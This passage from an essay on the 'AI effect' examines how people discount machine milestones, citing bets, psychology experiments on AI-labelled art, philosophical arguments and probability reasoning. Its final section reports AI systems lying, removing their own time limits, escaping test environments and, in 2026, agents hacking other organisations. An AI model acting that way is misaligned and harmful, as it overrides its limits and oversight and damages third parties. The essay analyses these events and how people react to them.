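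This reply is weaker than it looks, because Brundage needs eight tasks. A machine that did the four ordinary tasks, the two expert ones and the formal proofs would have done only seven, and would still have to write a Pulitzer-calibre book, write an Oscar-calibre screenplay or make a Nobel-calibre discovery. The ordinary tasks, apparently the first four, also include one that few adults could do, since a later clarification requires obituaries of the length and quality found in the *New York Times*.

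The bar is high because the bet combines two lists, one that Marcus had proposed as a standard for AGI and another that he had proposed as a standard for matching leading humans. Marcus could therefore win even if machines can do nearly everything that ordinary people can do at a desk. Combining the lists was still fair to Brundage, who accepted the terms and offered long odds, and it does not weaken their claim that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality.

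People have nevertheless used the list as a minimum standard. After Huang declared in September that AGI had arrived, Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, used the ten tasks to illustrate the abilities of a well-educated adult, and wrote that such an adult "can write an Oscar-caliber screenplay". Hardly any well-educated adults can do this, and Marcus and Brundage never claimed that they could.

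### Words that leave room for dispute

The vaguest words in the bet are "Pulitzer-caliber", "Oscar-caliber" and "Nobel-caliber". Juries pick a few winners from many good candidates, and critics often disagree with their choices. A blind comparison with past winners might help, but the judges would still have to decide which readers to ask and how many of them must prefer the machine's book.

The tasks about novels and code include the word "reliably" but don't specify an error rate. Most people would call a reader who answers 98 out of 100 questions correctly reliable, but a program that has to be bug-free fails if it has a single bug. "Little or no human involvement" is just as open to interpretation, as the arguments about the AI Scientist showed. The 20-out-of-20 rule for proofs is much clearer, although whoever picks the papers will greatly influence the result.

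An older Metaculus question, opened in 2020, shows what happens when the conditions are more specific. It asks when someone will announce the first "weakly general" AI, meaning a single system that can do four things:

- reliably pass a typed Turing test of the kind that would win the silver medal in Loebner's contest
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, such as WinoGrande
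- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten such exams
- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

The system must also be unified enough to explain its answers or describe its progress in the game, which rules out a bundle of specialised programs more firmly than the bet does. None of the four criteria requires exceptional ability, so meeting them would be weaker evidence of generality than completing eight of the tasks in the bet.

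These numbers prevent some arguments, but the conditions are still open to dispute. GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 on the SAT mathematics section in 2023, well above the required percentile, but nobody can show that a model trained on much of the web has seen fewer than ten SAT exams. The last Loebner contest took place in 2019, so someone has to decide whether a different experiment, such as Jones and Bergen's, is close enough. The word "reliably" appears in these conditions too. The conditions were written for systems trained for particular tests, and they fit large language models badly.

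People can find their own conditions ambiguous. In January 2026 the forecaster at Planned Obsolescence gave AI about a 20% chance of writing a paper from scratch by the end of the year that was good enough for a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. By August AI had solved more than a dozen open problems, and the forecaster was ready to declare the milestone reached. Then several people objected that AI could not explain its research well enough to write the paper. The forecaster, who had been thinking mainly of the mathematics, settled on calling the milestone "beaten in spirit".

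In March 2025 Litt bet the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu that within five years AI would not be able to produce, at a cost of $100,000 or less per paper, number theory papers good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. This standard was similarly ambiguous, since "*Annals*-quality" is hardly more precise than "Pulitzer-caliber". But Litt had conceded by August 2026, more than three years before the deadline, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*.

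## Experiments on how people react when machines match them

The best-known reactions to machines' successes come from people who said something memorable. Hofstadter and Kasparov changed their minds publicly, but people whose opinion of chess stayed the same in 1997 had no reason to say so in public. Essays on the AI effect tend to reason from such cases. Krašovec (2025) argues in *The AI effect today* that people experience their own intelligence as self-awareness and therefore deny that a machine without self-awareness is intelligent. This may be true of Searle, but showing that it is true of people in general would require a larger and less selective sample.

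### Which traits seem essential to being human

The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, then both at Stanford University, became interested in the question when AlphaGo was beating the best Go players. As Simmons (2023) recounts in *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI*, they noticed that people often sounded defensive and turned the conversation to what AI still couldn't do. To test whether AI changes people's idea of humanity, they drew up a list of 20 human attributes:

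- Ten that people share with AI: doing computations, using language, implementing rules, forecasting the future, using logic, communicating, recognising faces, remembering things, sensing temperatures and detecting sounds.
- Ten that are distinctively human: having culture, beliefs, a sense of humour, desires, a personality and relationships, being moral, being spiritual, feeling happy and feeling love.

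The researchers first asked 200 people how capable humans and AI were of each of the 20 attributes. The respondents rated humans higher on all of them, but the gap was much smaller for those classed as shared by humans and AI, so they broadly agreed with the classification.

In the main experiment, about 400 people read an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" and about 400 others read about the remarkable features of trees. Everyone then rated how essential each of the 20 attributes was to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctively human attributes higher than the tree readers did. In a later experiment, telling people that AI was improving had the same effect. Nearly 5,000 people took part in the experiments, according to Santoro and Monin's account for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology.

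Simmons reports the direction of the shift but not its size. With 400 people in each group, an experiment will usually detect a difference as small as a fifth of a standard deviation, so the effect could be reliable but small.

Santoro and Monin had also predicted that people who read about AI would consider the attributes humans share with it less essential to human nature, but participants did not. "So even if humans are no longer the best at logic," Santoro told Simmons, "they didn't say logic is less central to human nature." Of the study's predictions, this one was the closest to discounting. Participants put more weight on love and belief but did not downgrade logic, whereas Tesler's theorem would suggest that people downgrade what machines can do.

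The experiments therefore support the idea that news about AI changes what people consider essentially human, but only by making some traits seem more essential, not by making others seem less so. They provide little evidence about how people view intelligence, because the participants weren't asked about it. Someone can decide after reading about AlphaGo that humour is more central to being human, and still think that playing Go well takes great intelligence.

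The participants also read about AI in the months before ChatGPT became widely known. Many people who have since used a chatbot might no longer consider humour or personality distinctively human. Santoro and Monin wondered whether regular users would still feel threatened by AI advances.

### Later studies of changing standards

*Moving the Goal Posts*, a preprint, looked for a similar shift in how people judge human art. It compared discussions in Reddit's art forums and reviews on the website Artnet from before and after the release of ChatGPT. After the release, the writers gave more importance to criteria that do not apply to AI. But other things also changed around that time, including the spread of image generators, and the people posting were not necessarily the same. An experiment avoids both problems. Participants who first evaluated an AI-made sculpture gave more weight to such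 criteria when judging a human's sculpture than participants who had seen only human work.

Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2024), in *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind*, found people moving in the opposite direction. They questioned the same people before and after showing them answers written by language models. Afterwards, participants rated their own abilities to act and to feel more highly, but considered these abilities less uniquely human. This does not contradict Santoro and Monin, since a trait can be essential to humans without being unique to them. But people determined to reserve these abilities for humans would hardly have come to see them as less uniquely human.

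People can also lower their view of humans. In the experiments reported in *AI-induced dehumanization*, participants came to judge real people as less human, closer to how they judged machines. When the machines had abilities incompatible with being human, the effect reversed and participants judged people as more human by contrast. The reaction therefore depends on the kind of machine people have in mind, which makes a single general tendency less likely.

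Changes in language are harder to interpret. In *Creativity Reconsidered*, Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026) counted uses of the phrase "creative AI" in English-language books and news up to 2022 and found a sharp rise, which began in books around 2017. They think writers have become more comfortable calling AI creative, though they acknowledge that some of the writers may have been denying that it is. The phrase can also mean AI for creative work, just as "medical AI" means AI for medicine. At most, the counts are weak evidence that people were extending the word "creative" to machines, contrary to what the AI effect would lead us to expect.

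Pearson and colleagues argue against philosophers who say that creativity requires a conscious intention. One of these philosophers, Berys Gaut, wrote in 2010 that someone who knocked over some paints and happened to make a beautiful picture would not have been creative. Like Jefferson, Gaut could dismiss today's machines without changing his standard.

### The same work under two labels

A more common kind of experiment changes only what people believe about a work's maker. Horton and colleagues (2023), in *Will AI art devalue human creativity?*, ran six of these with 2,965 people. In the first, 119 participants rated 28 pictures for qualities such as skill, colour and emotion. Half the pictures were lesser-known paintings by established artists and half were AI imitations of their styles. Each participant saw 14 pictures randomly labelled as human-made and 14 as AI-made.

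The AI label lowered the average rating by 0.18 points on a seven-point scale. Horton and colleagues report this as an effect size, d, of 0.51, which sounds much larger. This d is the average difference between a person's two sets of ratings, divided by how much that difference varied from person to person, so it measures how consistent the penalty was. If the differences followed a bell curve, about seven in ten participants gave lower ratings to the pictures with the AI label, but most of them lowered their ratings only slightly. The drop was largest for how expensive the pictures seemed (0.45 points), followed by skill (0.30).

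More than 70% of participants said they could not have told the two kinds of picture apart without the labels. They still rated the pictures labelled as AI-made as less colourful and less bright, which is hard to justify.

That part of the bias disappeared in the second experiment, in which each of 415 people saw pictures under only one condition. Those who believed that AI had made everything still rated the pictures as less skilful and less expensive than people who saw no labels did, but most of the other differences disappeared too. People in the first experiment had been encouraged to compare humans with machines, which probably exaggerated the effect. In three later experiments, a painting labelled as human-made got better ratings when it followed one labelled as AI-made than when it followed another labelled as human-made. As in Santoro and Monin's experiments, thinking about machines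 raised people's opinion of humans.

Labels also affect how people judge writing. *The authenticity penalty* summarises 16 experiments by Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans on creative writing. Telling readers about AI's involvement lowered their ratings by an average of 6.2%, with a d of 0.24. With a d of that size between two groups, a random reader who knew about the AI would give a lower rating than one who did not about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the label made no difference. The results for music are mixed. *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (2025) describes one study that found no consistent bias with contemporary pop, and another in which listeners liked classical excerpts less when told an AI had composed them.

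In *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art*, De Rooij (2025) combined the results of many such experiments on art, published between 2017 and 2024. The AI label had a small negative effect on what viewers perceived in a picture, how they felt about it and how they valued it, and a moderate negative effect on judgements that draw on knowledge and meaning. The results varied so much between studies that De Rooij doubted the bias was a general feature of how people see AI art. The bias also varied with age, which De Rooij took as a sign of a generational shift, although comparing people of different ages at one time cannot show whether anyone's attitude has changed.

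### What the labels reveal about discounting

People give a work less credit when they believe a machine made it. This penalty doesn't show that they have discounted anything, because someone who always preferred human art can produce it without changing their mind.

Some of the penalty is also reasonable. A program can produce another picture in seconds, so a buyer has good reason to pay less for its work. In *Assessing Emotion and Sensitivity of AI Artwork*, the AI label reduced the emotion that viewers felt (d = 0.35) and the sensitivity they attributed to the artist (d = 0.68). Prejudice is hardly necessary to explain the second result, because most people would expect a person to be more sensitive than a program. A label can even affect things unrelated to the quality of the work. In *When AI Does the Work*, Milanova and Wang (2026) found that people who evaluated public health slogans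 considered the task itself less meaningful if they thought an AI had written them.

The experiments are more useful for comparing two explanations of the AI effect. Tesler's is that people discount an achievement because a machine did it, and Turing's is that they discount it because they understand how the machine did it. In one experiment, Horton and colleagues described the artist as a program that "imagines and paints images entirely of its own accord". Viewers learned nothing from this about how the program works, yet their estimates of the paintings' value fell, as Tesler's explanation predicts. The viewers may still have had their own ideas about how such programs work.

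Wounded pride may be part of the explanation too. *Defending humankind* (Millet, Buehler and colleagues, 2023) found a larger label effect among people who believed that only humans can be creative. But pride cannot be the direct cause in every case, because AI models show the label effect too. *The human-authorship halo* (Haverals, 2025) asked 556 people and 13 AI models to compare passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau with versions by GPT-4, sometimes with the labels swapped. Both groups favoured whichever passage was labelled as human, the models more strongly. Haverals suggests that the models learned the bias from people during training.

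In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) analysed a test that Alexander posted on his blog in 2024, in which 11,123 people judged whether each of 50 pictures was made by a human or an AI. Participants believed their own favourite was human-made 77% of the time, while other participants believed the same pictures were human-made only 55% of the time. The gap was similar whether a human or an AI had made the favourite. Even among those with the lowest opinion of AI art, at least a third chose as their favourite an AI picture that they believed a person had made.

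As in the Czech poetry study, it is unclear whether participants liked a picture because they thought a human had made it or thought so because they liked it, since they named their favourite after making all their guesses. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in Porter and Machery's poetry data, where readers rated each poem before guessing its author, although they might already have suspected who or what wrote it. If people do infer a human artist from good work, a machine may get no credit for its best pictures, because viewers won't realise that a machine made them.

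### How much mind people see in chatbots

*Theory of Mind about Large Language Models* (Stone, 2025) is evidence that people do not generally refuse to credit machines with intelligence. Its 529 participants rated ChatGPT's capacity for thinking above that of infants, animals and robots, though below that of adults. They rated its capacity for experience, such as feeling, below that of everything except robots. Participants read a news story that described language models in either human or computational terms, and the difference had no effect on their ratings. Turing's account might lead us to expect less credit after the computational story. The result is only weak evidence against Turing, though, because a metaphor in a news story explains far less about a language model than Turing's operator knew about the paper machine.

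*The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) reports that users have come to believe that language models can have experiences, including emotions and consciousness, often against expert opinion. This is closer to the ELIZA effect than to the AI effect. But participants in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) rated ChatGPT as no more able to feel pleasure and pain than a rock, and placed AI systems' capacity to plan and act somewhere between that of inanimate objects and ants. The answers evidently depend a great deal on the question and on what people compare the machine with. Still, the surveys show that at least some people attribute some kind of mind to machines.

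A survey that Anthropic published in October 2026 gives another reason to doubt that the public is in denial. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked 10,980 American adults and 1,334 Anthropic staff mostly the same questions. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do but disagreed about the future, with 91% of staff and 39% of the public expecting AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Among those who used AI at work, 59% of staff and 26% of the public said that it cut the time for a task by at least three-quarters.

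If ordinary people habitually belittled machines' achievements, we would expect them to rate current AI much lower than its builders do. But a person can accept that a machine can do something, as Hofstadter accepted that Deep Blue could play chess, without agreeing that it takes intelligence.

### The missing studies over time

Monin told Simmons in 2023 that the effect he had found was probably growing outside the laboratory. The creative-writing experiments provide a rough check on a related attitude. Raj told PsyPost that the penalty in those experiments lasted through about two years of data collection. AI improved quickly in that time, but the penalty neither grew as machines became more of a threat nor faded as people got used to them. Two years is short, however, and the experiments measured ratings of stories, not beliefs about intelligence.

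No published study appears to have asked the same people what a milestone would show about machine intelligence, waited for a machine to reach it, and then asked them again. Jacobs and colleagues questioned the same people twice, but they did so before and after a set of chatbot answers, not a milestone. The Oxford Internet Institute's project *The Social Effects of AI Interaction* is about how prolonged use of AI changes people's view of other humans, a subject on which, according to the project, little is known. It would not show how people react to milestones either, because using a chatbot every day is different from watching a machine reach a milestone.

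Comparing separate surveys from before and after a machine matches people at a task would not show whether individuals changed their minds. The share of people who think chess takes intelligence could fall just because younger people replaced older ones. Asking people to recall their earlier views would not work well either, since they may misremember them once they know the outcome.

A better study would start with several feats that machines have not yet achieved, such as settling P versus NP or writing a Pulitzer-calibre novel. Participants would rate how much each feat would reveal about a machine's intelligence and say what kind of method they expected it to require. Once a machine had achieved one of the feats, the researchers would repeat the questions about all of them. If ratings fell only for that feat, the machine's success would be the likely cause. The answers about method would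 help distinguish participants who lowered their ratings after learning something surprising about how the machine did it from those who had no such reason.

Some of the questions already exist. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025) gave researchers a list of possible criteria for intelligence, with a short definition of each, and the same researchers could answer again after the next major result. It is too late to do this for the largest recent milestone. Many mathematicians must have had an opinion last summer about what it would mean for a machine to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but nobody seems to have collected their opinions before November.

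## What the discounts have in common and when they are justified

Nobody surveyed the same people before and after a milestone, so the best evidence that standards changed is what people wrote beforehand. The table gives these earlier statements for the eight tests.

| Test | Who proposed it, and as what | When a machine met it | Main reasons for discounting | Did anyone give them beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
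| Beating the chess champion | Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958), as close to sufficient | 1997 | Brute-force search, no other abilities | Yes: Shannon worried about brute force in 1950 |
| Passing for human | Turing (1950), as sufficient or as strong evidence | 2025, in short conversations | People are easy to fool, and the machine only imitates | Yes: Block and Searle, around 1980 |
| Working out pronouns | Levesque (2011), as close to sufficient for common sense | 2019 | Shortcuts, contamination | Partly: Levesque designed the pairs to block some shortcuts |
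| Writing poetry and music | Jefferson (1949), as necessary, and only if the machine felt something | 1997 for music and 2024 for poems, in blind tests of short works | It recombines human work, and nobody meant it | Yes, about feeling: Jefferson himself |
| Proving new theorems | Simon and Newell (1958), as a forecast, not a test | 1996 for a minor theorem, 2026 for famous ones | Early theorems were minor, and later proofs explain little | Yes, about explaining: Thurston in 1994 |
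| Publishing a paper alone | Alexander (2024), as a possible sufficient test | Nearly, in 2025 | Easy venue, and people chose the papers | Yes: Alexander forecast a marginal success |
| Inventing a technology | Alexander (2024), as a possible sufficient test | 2005, by Koza's criteria | It generates and filters, and people set the goal | Only for later systems: Alexander in 2024 |
| Skill in many fields | Alexander (2024), as a possible sufficient test | Partly, in 2026 | No lasting memory, unreliable, needs vast training data | Partly: Chollet in 2019, about efficient learning |

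In every row except the one about inventing a technology, somebody had given at least part of the reason for the discount before a machine first succeeded. This critic was often not the person who had proposed the test, so prevailing opinion could shift from one camp to the other without anyone changing their mind. But AI has had so many commentators that somebody will have raised almost any objection in advance, and a person who adopts one only after the machine succeeds may still be looking for an excuse.

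### Seven kinds of reason

- Known method: people can see how the machine did it, and the method looks unintelligent, like Deep Blue's search.
- Human help: people did part of the work, such as choosing which of the AI Scientist's papers to submit.
- Contamination: the machine may have seen the answers, as critics suspected with the pronoun test.
- Narrowness: the machine can do little else.
- Low bar: the test was easier than it sounded, like a workshop that accepts 70% of papers.
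- No understanding: the machine gives the right answers without grasping what they mean.
- Wrong goal: the feat only stood in for something people value more, such as a poem that somebody meant.

Researchers can settle many disputes about the first five discounts with evidence: they can examine the program, take away the help, write new questions, try other tasks or choose a harder venue. Whether evidence can settle a dispute about understanding depends on what the critic means by the word. A critic who says the goal was wrong may accept every claim about the machine's ability.

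Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, puts the most weight on human help, which he calls "anthropogenic debt". He lists 17 things that people contribute to a language model's success, from the training data to the prompt, and only one that the machine contributes, which is adjusting its own parameters. He compares the model to a runner who drives almost all of a marathon and walks across the finish line. The count proves little, because the contributions may not be equally important. Everything the model has learned is in its parameters, so adjusting them may matter more than the other 17 contributions. People also start with much that they did not create, including their brains and their language.

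### Alexander's three explanations

In his essay for Astral Codex Ten, Alexander offers three explanations of the pattern. Intelligence may be easier to mimic than anyone expected, people may be too proud ever to grant it to machines, or the concept may be meaningless because intelligence always turns out to consist of parts that do not look intelligent. He accepts all three. A single advance feels to him like a mere trick, but after a long series of them the critics seem to be unfairly raising their standards. On sober reflection, he suspects that the unintelligent parts are the real explanation.

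Mimicry explains ELIZA and Eugene Goostman well, and probably some of the early scores on the pronoun test. It works less well where success doesn't depend on appearances, as when Deep Blue won at chess or a program produces a proof that Lean accepts. The essay *Reframing the "AI Effect"* offers a better explanation for chess. People use many abilities when they play, so they assumed that a machine would need all of them too. The essay concludes that tasks we thought would require "strong" AI, with general human-level intelligence, turned out to be possible with "weak" AI built for one narrow task. This also fits the evolved antenna and AlphaGeometry, but it is less useful for explaining a language model that does many of these things without a separate program for each.

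Pride does not seem to explain every refusal to credit a machine. If it did, the machine's method should hardly matter, but Kasparov rated AlphaZero far above Deep Blue. The Fields medallists also wrote of ideas that AI had conceived, and the people in Santoro and Monin's experiments did not downgrade logic after reading about AI. Pride may still partly explain why people rate work lower when it is labelled as AI-made.

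The idea that intelligence is made of unintelligent parts extends Turing's 1948 remark. Alexander argues that any intelligence looks like search, statistics or pattern matching once we know how it works, and that only the kinds we do not understand seem magical. His argument fits how people talked about Deep Blue, and it implies, as McDermott argued, that a full explanation of the brain would be just as disappointing.

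This does not show that the concept of intelligence is meaningless. A reply to Alexander on the blog Rad Geek People's Daily suggests that intelligence is a "family resemblance" concept, whose examples overlap without all sharing one feature. A whole often has distinctive properties that its parts lack. No single water molecule is wet, for example, but we can still tell a wet towel from a dry one.

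### Why success does not reveal the method

People who revise a test after a machine has passed it can point out that very different methods may produce the same answer. Roitblat illustrates this with the puzzle of whether 31 dominoes, each the size of two squares, can cover the 62 squares left when two opposite corners are removed from a chequerboard. A program could try every arrangement and report that none works. Or someone might notice that the missing corners were the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Each domino covers one square of each colour, so the task is impossible. The colour argument also settles larger boards immediately, while the program would have to start its search again.

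An answer alone does not show which method produced it, so Roitblat calls it a fallacy to infer intelligence from success. Even if every intelligent machine would pass a test, a machine may pass by other means, like a student who has memorised the answer key.

Block and Searle took this defence to its limit by imagining machines that converse perfectly. Block's machine, described in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, takes its replies from a table. Programmers list every conversation that two people could type in an hour and keep those in which one side always replies sensibly. To give the machine a consistent personality, they might write its replies as Block's Aunt Bertha would. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second sentence. After the interrogator's next sentence, it looks for conversations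 that begin with all three sentences, and carries on in the same way.

The machine would always reply sensibly, yet Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply. He compares it to a man who plays two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other, so that the grandmasters are really playing each other. The man is certain to win one game and lose the other, or to draw both, but anyone who knew the trick would give him no credit for his chess.

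Nobody could build the table, because it would be too large. Block considers a rough estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences, which would allow 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations of 100 sentences, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that an imaginary counterexample is enough to refute a definition, and that his target is the definition of intelligence as nothing more than the capacity to reply sensibly. But the size of the table matters when we judge real machines. A language model cannot have stored a reply for every possible conversation, so it must work in some other way, and we can't tell from Block's example whether that way is intelligent.

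Block allowed that a machine could be intelligent without thinking as we do. He would accept Martians as intelligent even if their minds worked differently from ours, and he thought that a machine able to learn and solve problems would have an intelligence of its own, even though people had built it. He also warned that human judges might be too chauvinistic to recognise an intelligent machine, and too easily fooled by a mindless one. The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami replied in *Behaviorism and psychologism* that Block's machine is shown to be unintelligent by its use of language, not by the process inside it. If Ben-Yami is right, the example doesn't show that we need to look inside a machine to judge whether it is intelligent.

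Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, argues that running a program of any kind is not enough for understanding. He imagines himself locked in a room with Chinese texts that he cannot read and a set of rules in English. People pass him questions in Chinese. He uses the rules to match characters by their shapes and passes back answers as good as a native speaker's. He still doesn't understand a word of Chinese, and he concludes that a computer running the same program wouldn't either.

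The usual reply is that the man does not understand Chinese but the whole system, including the rules and the notes, does. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and notes and work outdoors. He would then be the whole system, and he still would not understand Chinese. A defender can say that the memorised program forms a second mind within the man, which he has no access to. Searle objects that the only evidence for this second mind is the quality of the answers, and the dispute is about whether good answers are enough to show understanding. But Searle's conclusion relies on what the man would be aware of, which is a poor guide to a program far too large for anyone to memorise.

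Block and Searle had both said decades earlier that good conversation was not enough, so they did not change their standards by remaining unimpressed when machines learned to converse. Block could still accept a machine whose internal workings were rich enough, while Searle could accept only one with the same causal powers as a brain, regardless of what it could do.

### How much a feat should change our minds

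Success can be good evidence of intelligence without proving it. The evidence is stronger when an unintelligent machine would be less likely to succeed.

Suppose someone gives a machine a 10% chance of being intelligent, or odds of 1 to 9, and thinks an intelligent machine is 50 times as likely as an unintelligent one to manage a certain feat. When the machine manages it, the odds become 50 to 9, a probability of about 85%. Then they learn of a method that lets unintelligent machines manage the feat half as often as intelligent ones. The ratio falls from 50 to 2, so the odds become 2 to 9, a probability of about 18%. This person has corrected a mistake about what the feat requires, as Hofstadter did about chess, without changing what they mean by intelligence.

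The same arithmetic limits how much anyone can discount these feats. A ratio of 2 still favours intelligence, and weak evidence adds up. If one machine managed eight such feats, each independent of the others, the odds would rise from 1:9 (10%) to 256:9 (97%). Dismissing each feat and returning to 10% before considering the next is a serious error.

However, the feats are probably not independent, and the more they have in common, the less evidence eight of them provide beyond the first. Training on much of the world's published text exposes a model to poems, chess games, proofs and scientific papers. If that training is a shortcut to one feat, it may be a shortcut to several. In the extreme case, a single shortcut works either for all eight feats or for none. The eight successes then count as one, and the probability is still 18%. If the feats depend on three separate shortcuts, the odds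 are 2³ to 9, a probability of 47%.

Feats by different machines do not add up in this way, because Deep Blue's chess is not evidence about EMI. This is a good reason to be more impressed by one system with many skills than by the same skills spread across many systems.

A fair observer also has to revise upwards. Someone who lowered the ratio because a model might have seen the test questions should raise it again when a model solves new ones, as several did at the 2025 Olympiad. Anyone who has repeatedly overestimated what a feat requires should start with a lower ratio for the next feat, and say so before a machine attempts it.

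### Three checks for a fair discount

A reason for discounting a milestone is more likely to be a correction than an excuse if the critic stated it before the milestone was reached, would apply it equally to a human, and can use it to predict a failure that people can look for.

Stating a reason beforehand prevents people from choosing it to fit the result. ARC Prize did this when it said that a perfect score on its games would not prove AGI. But a reason that comes late can still be sound. *Summits and Goalposts*, an essay about when critics may move goalposts, gives an example from a seminar on AI companions. A student with close online friends realised that they had always assumed they would meet if one of them travelled nearby. Nobody had thought to call this part of friendship, because human friends can always meet in principle. A critic with a late reason needs better answers to the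 other two questions.

The table applies those two questions to the seven kinds of reason.

| Reason | Would we say it of a person? | What failure does it predict? |
|---|---|---|
| Known method | Rarely, unless the person only copied | Poor results where the method no longer works, as on McCarthy's very wide chessboard |
| Human help | Yes, if others did the hard part | Worse results without the help |
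| Contamination | Yes, if the exam answers had leaked | Lower scores on new questions |
| Narrowness | Yes, when judging general ability | Failure at other tasks |
| Low bar | Yes | Failure at a harder version |
| No understanding | Yes, of a student who recites answers | Mistakes when someone rephrases the question, but none on Searle's view |
| Wrong goal | Often | Usually none, because the dispute is about values |

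Contamination and a low bar are the best-justified reasons for discounting a milestone. Searle's argument is the weakest, though it could still be true. He exempts people from it because they have brains, and he doesn't predict any mistake that anyone could look for in a machine.

*Summits and Goalposts* bases its own test on the work of the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos. Astronomers who believed that everything circled the Earth kept adding smaller circles to explain the planets' movements after the fact. Later astronomers noticed Uranus straying from its expected path and calculated where an unseen planet must be, and Johann Galle found Neptune there. The essay compares the ARC-AGI tests to the search for Neptune because each new version specifies abilities that machines are still expected to lack. Models failed the third version at first, but Astra has since done far better, which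 shows that it was a real prediction.

Roitblat also made a testable prediction in 2025, that language models could repeat known solutions to problems that need insight but could not solve such problems when nobody knew the answer. The theorems of 2026 showed that he was wrong, unless all of them could be proved without insight. He separately claimed that people still have to turn vague problems into well-defined ones before a machine can solve them. The theorems do not refute this, since people had stated each of those problems precisely.

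Critics who propose a new standard should face the same questions. Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, accept that chatbots seem to handle language as well as we do. They attribute the remaining limitations to the lack of a body and an apparent lack of awareness, and they consider a body and awareness essential to humanity's most distinctive achievements, such as symphonies and complex scientific theories. This claim is fair because a great scientific theory from a machine without a body would count against it. Critics who still demanded a body after that would be treating it as part of the definition of intelligence rather than as an explanation of what machines cannot do.

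### Signs of danger

Alexander expected people to discount signs of danger in the same way, and feared that "nothing will ever seem scary after a real AI does it". He wrote that in 2010 it was easy to say what a dangerous AI would do: lie to users, act against its creators' wishes, edit its own code or try to break out of its test environment. By September 2024, AI systems had done all of these things in some form, and each time there was a dull explanation. The AI Scientist, for example, had removed its own time limit because its coding tool was built to fix any error it met, and running out of time had appeared as an error. Alexander could imagine a future in which everybody knows that AIs sometimes try to escape but leaves the problem to cybersecurity specialists.

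Some AI researchers have similar doubts about "red lines", limits that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments if an AI crosses them. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 and found them divided on the idea. One, from a leading AI company, thought any fixed threshold might look "pretty silly" in hindsight, because reaching it might not turn out to be a big deal. Another said the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the underlying danger. Milestones for intelligence had the same problem, since beating the world champion was a precise goal but turned out to require little general intelligence.

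In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken out of test environments and hacked other organisations. Alexander had imagined people ignoring something close to this. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI paused its model training, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

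A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counts 1,224 signatures and quotes endorsements from OpenAI and Anthropic.

The letter is only moderate evidence against Alexander. Its signatories ask for preparation, not an immediate slowdown, and don't mention the hacking. An early count in Mowshowitz's commentary suggests that about 4% of staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed, although people can be worried without signing. Axios also describes disclosures in April and June that had already increased the pressure for a slowdown. Still, OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief executive both signed, and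 they probably wouldn't have if they found the risks boring.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or slip to January. The Commission says only that it has asked for information and is assessing the replies. Under the EU's AI Act, it can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales, but the Act exempts research. Lawyers were already contesting its reach in October, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). If the Commission goes ahead, it will be treating the hacking as a possible failure to manage the risks of AI as well as a security problem.

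Other people did dismiss the hacking. Platformer, a technology newsletter, quoted a reader who called it "basically a marketing pitch". Alexander had predicted that people would accept the company's account and find it boring, but this reader distrusted it. O'Callahan (2026), a signatory, suspects in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* that people who question the signatories' motives are partly afraid of what it would mean if the warnings were sincere. He offers no evidence for this, and his explanation has the same weakness as explaining every discount by pride. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum wrote in *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* that society was "still mostly not waking up". But Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, thought that politicians seemed to be taking some of the questions seriously.

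Alexander's prediction that nothing would seem scary has therefore failed, at least so far. A weaker version, that AI seems scary only once it does damage, may be true. His examples from 2024 did little harm and caused little alarm, whereas the agents of 2026 broke into the systems of real organisations. If people wait for damage before they respond, they will miss the harmless early signs that would have given them the most time to prepare.

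Mistakes about danger also do more harm than mistakes about intelligence. It is reasonable not to call a machine intelligent yet if the evidence leaves an 18% chance that it is, but if there is an 18% chance that an agent will attack another company's computers, its developers should fix the problem before running it again.
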